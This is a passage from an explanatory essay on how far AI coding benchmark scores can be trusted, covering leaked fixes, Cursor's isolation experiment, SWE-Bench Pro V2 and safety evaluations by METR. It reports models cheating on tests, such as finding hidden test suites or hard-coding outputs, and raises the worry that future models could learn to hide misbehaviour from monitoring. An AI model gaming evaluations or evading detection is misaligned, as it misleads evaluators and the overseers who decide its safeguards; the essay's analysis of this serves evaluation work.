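The unreliable label still helped participants avoid lemons and make better decisions, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, the label helped less, and participants were also worse at using it.

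Without labels, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned slowly from feedback. Another group faced nine bad systems and one good one, and had enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They still gave it only about 58% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time.

These results support the claim that people pass up good systems they can't identify, but not the claim that people subtract the right amount from every score. Real buyers might do better, since the participants didn't choose software for a living. The lemons were also extreme, with an average accuracy of only 15%, and the sellers couldn't change their prices or learn to game the label.

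Akerlof also discusses institutions that can counteract the problem, such as guarantees and brand names. Independent evaluations and published trajectories could do the same for benchmarks. Outside ratings can restore trust, but people can also game them. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that hygiene grades improved restaurant practices and that public ratings in health care led some providers to select lower-risk patients.

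### How much a lead of a few points is worth

If every score were inflated by the same amount, readers could still compare models. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show how uneven the inflation can be. Cursor tested 18 settings, meaning combinations of a model and an effort level, first in its standard harness and then with later history removed and internet access restricted. These are six of them, with ranks among all 18:

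| Setting | Standard score | Standard rank | Isolated score | Isolated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 1 | 82.03% | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 3 | 80.47% | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 8 | 74.36% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 9 | 71.60% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 10 | 75.20% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 15 | 76.06% | 8 |

In the standard harness, Composer 2.5 was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6, but with isolation it was 4.5 points behind and came last. Opus 4.6's score fell by 0.27 points, less than one of the benchmark's 300 tasks is worth, but it rose from 15th to 8th because other settings fell further.

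The ranks make the change look larger than it was, because under isolation the settings in 8th to 17th place are within 3.4 points of each other, or about ten tasks. Even with the repaired scores, 8th place is not clearly better than 15th.

The 18 settings form 153 pairs. In 74 of them, the two standard scores are within four points of each other, and isolation reverses the order in 30 of these. It reverses none of the 79 pairs with larger gaps. Some of the 30 reversals may be due to chance, since a few isolated scores are almost identical and repeating the standard test would also have changed the order a little.

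In this comparison, a lead of under four points was not a reliable sign of the better setting, but a setting with a larger lead was better every time. The top seven settings were also the same with and without isolation. However, the standard table greatly exaggerated Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6, both at maximum effort, which was 14.8 points without isolation and 6.0 with it.

The four-point figure isn't a general rule. On SWE-Bench Pro, isolation lowered Composer's score far more than Opus 4.6's, so leakage could have hidden a much larger real difference there.

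### Evidence that much of the ability is real

Cursor's results also include models that barely depended on leaked fixes. On Multilingual, both Opus 4.6 settings lost less than a point, and GPT-5.5 at medium effort lost 1.1 points. If retrieval had produced most of their scores, isolation should have lowered them much more.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, replied on Hacker News to OpenAI's article. He called Verified "saturated" at 93.9%, then the top score, but said models below that level still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually saturate and his team had already released newer ones.

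Press has an interest in defending his benchmark, and his comment doesn't address contamination or faulty tests. A weaker model could still climb from 70% to 90% by memorising fixes. But his point fits how practitioners use scores. Gaming mostly pushes scores up, so a model that gets 40% when its rivals get 90% is probably weaker at this kind of task, provided its harness works properly.

METR took a similar view after project maintainers rejected many patches that had passed Verified's tests. It recommends that forecasters treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence.

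The strongest results come from SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has repaired instructions, blocks internet access and grades solutions in a clean container. Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems on it, each combining a model, an effort setting and a harness. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%), and even the weakest system, based on Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%.

The models may still have memorised fixes in training, but 27 tasks with corrected instructions give some indication of how much this matters. Dan and colleagues report that every system they tried had failed 18 of these tasks before the corrections, and that all the leading systems solved 15 of the 27 afterwards. Models that were reproducing the published fixes from memory wouldn't have needed the corrections, which suggests that the models were following the instructions on those tasks, although they might still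 have remembered other parts of the fixes.

V2 is therefore fairly strong evidence that current models can take a detailed description of a change to a large, real project and write code that passes its tests, without looking up the answer or tampering with the grader. It is weaker evidence of how they would do on unfamiliar private code or with vague instructions.

It also can't rank the best models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, two tasks behind Opus 5, and Dan and colleagues write that differences this small "are not capability differences". They also selected 51 hard tasks, mostly ones that several models had failed. On those, the 11 systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 30, although the two scored about the same on the other 591 tasks.

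Dan and colleagues argue that a nearly solved benchmark can still distinguish between cheaper models, reveal when a product update has broken something, and compare costs. Kimi K3 solved about the same share of tasks in each of three harnesses, but one harness used twice as many tokens per solved task as another.

### Safety decisions that depend on scores

A buyer who trusts an unreliable score may waste money, but AI companies also use capability tests to decide how to release a model. OpenAI says coding evaluations inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks.

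OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two smaller models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI chose its safeguards accordingly. A test that greatly understates a model's abilities could therefore leave it with too few safeguards, while one that overstates them could lead to needless restrictions or draw researchers to the wrong problem.

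A buyer can sensibly discount a suspicious score, but doing so can be dangerous for a safety evaluator such as METR. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, it may underestimate a model that could also have done the tasks without cheating. Finding a hidden test suite also takes skill, and that skill could matter for cybersecurity even when it has nothing to do with the assigned task.

METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, so it judged the model using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That may be right, but the conclusion depended more on figures from the company METR was evaluating because METR's own test had failed. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions,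 but it cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents. METR would be more concerned if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating can therefore mean either that a model is honest or that the monitoring has stopped working.

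Evaluators have started to change their tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research. The five tasks it used included a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's latest tests of public models and warned that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

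According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. A model can't pass such a task by hard-coding an expected output, but grading it takes experts' time and depends on their judgment.

### What to ask about a published score

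A reader can't rerun most benchmarks, but a few questions help in judging how much a score is worth:

- **What could the agent reach?** A score on old public bugs means little if the agent had open internet access or the project's later history.
- **Which version of the benchmark was it?** Pro and Pro V2 have similar names but different tasks and grading. An old copy of a test environment may also contain leaks that the maintainers have since fixed.
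- **Which harness and effort setting did the developer use?** On V2, a model called Inkling scored 84.1% in one harness and 91.6% in another. In Cursor's standard harness, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% on Multilingual at low effort and 91.2% at maximum.
- **Was it one attempt per task, or the best of several?** The two kinds of score can't be compared directly.
- **What happened to attempts that involved cheating?** The developer should say how it looked for them and how it counted them. Published trajectories let other people check.
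- **Is the lead large enough to matter?** It should be clearly larger than the effects of chance, harness and isolation. If the developer doesn't report those, a lead of two or three points is a poor reason to switch models.
- **Does the model also do well on new or private tasks?** A similar lead there is better evidence of skill than another point on a benchmark whose answers are public.
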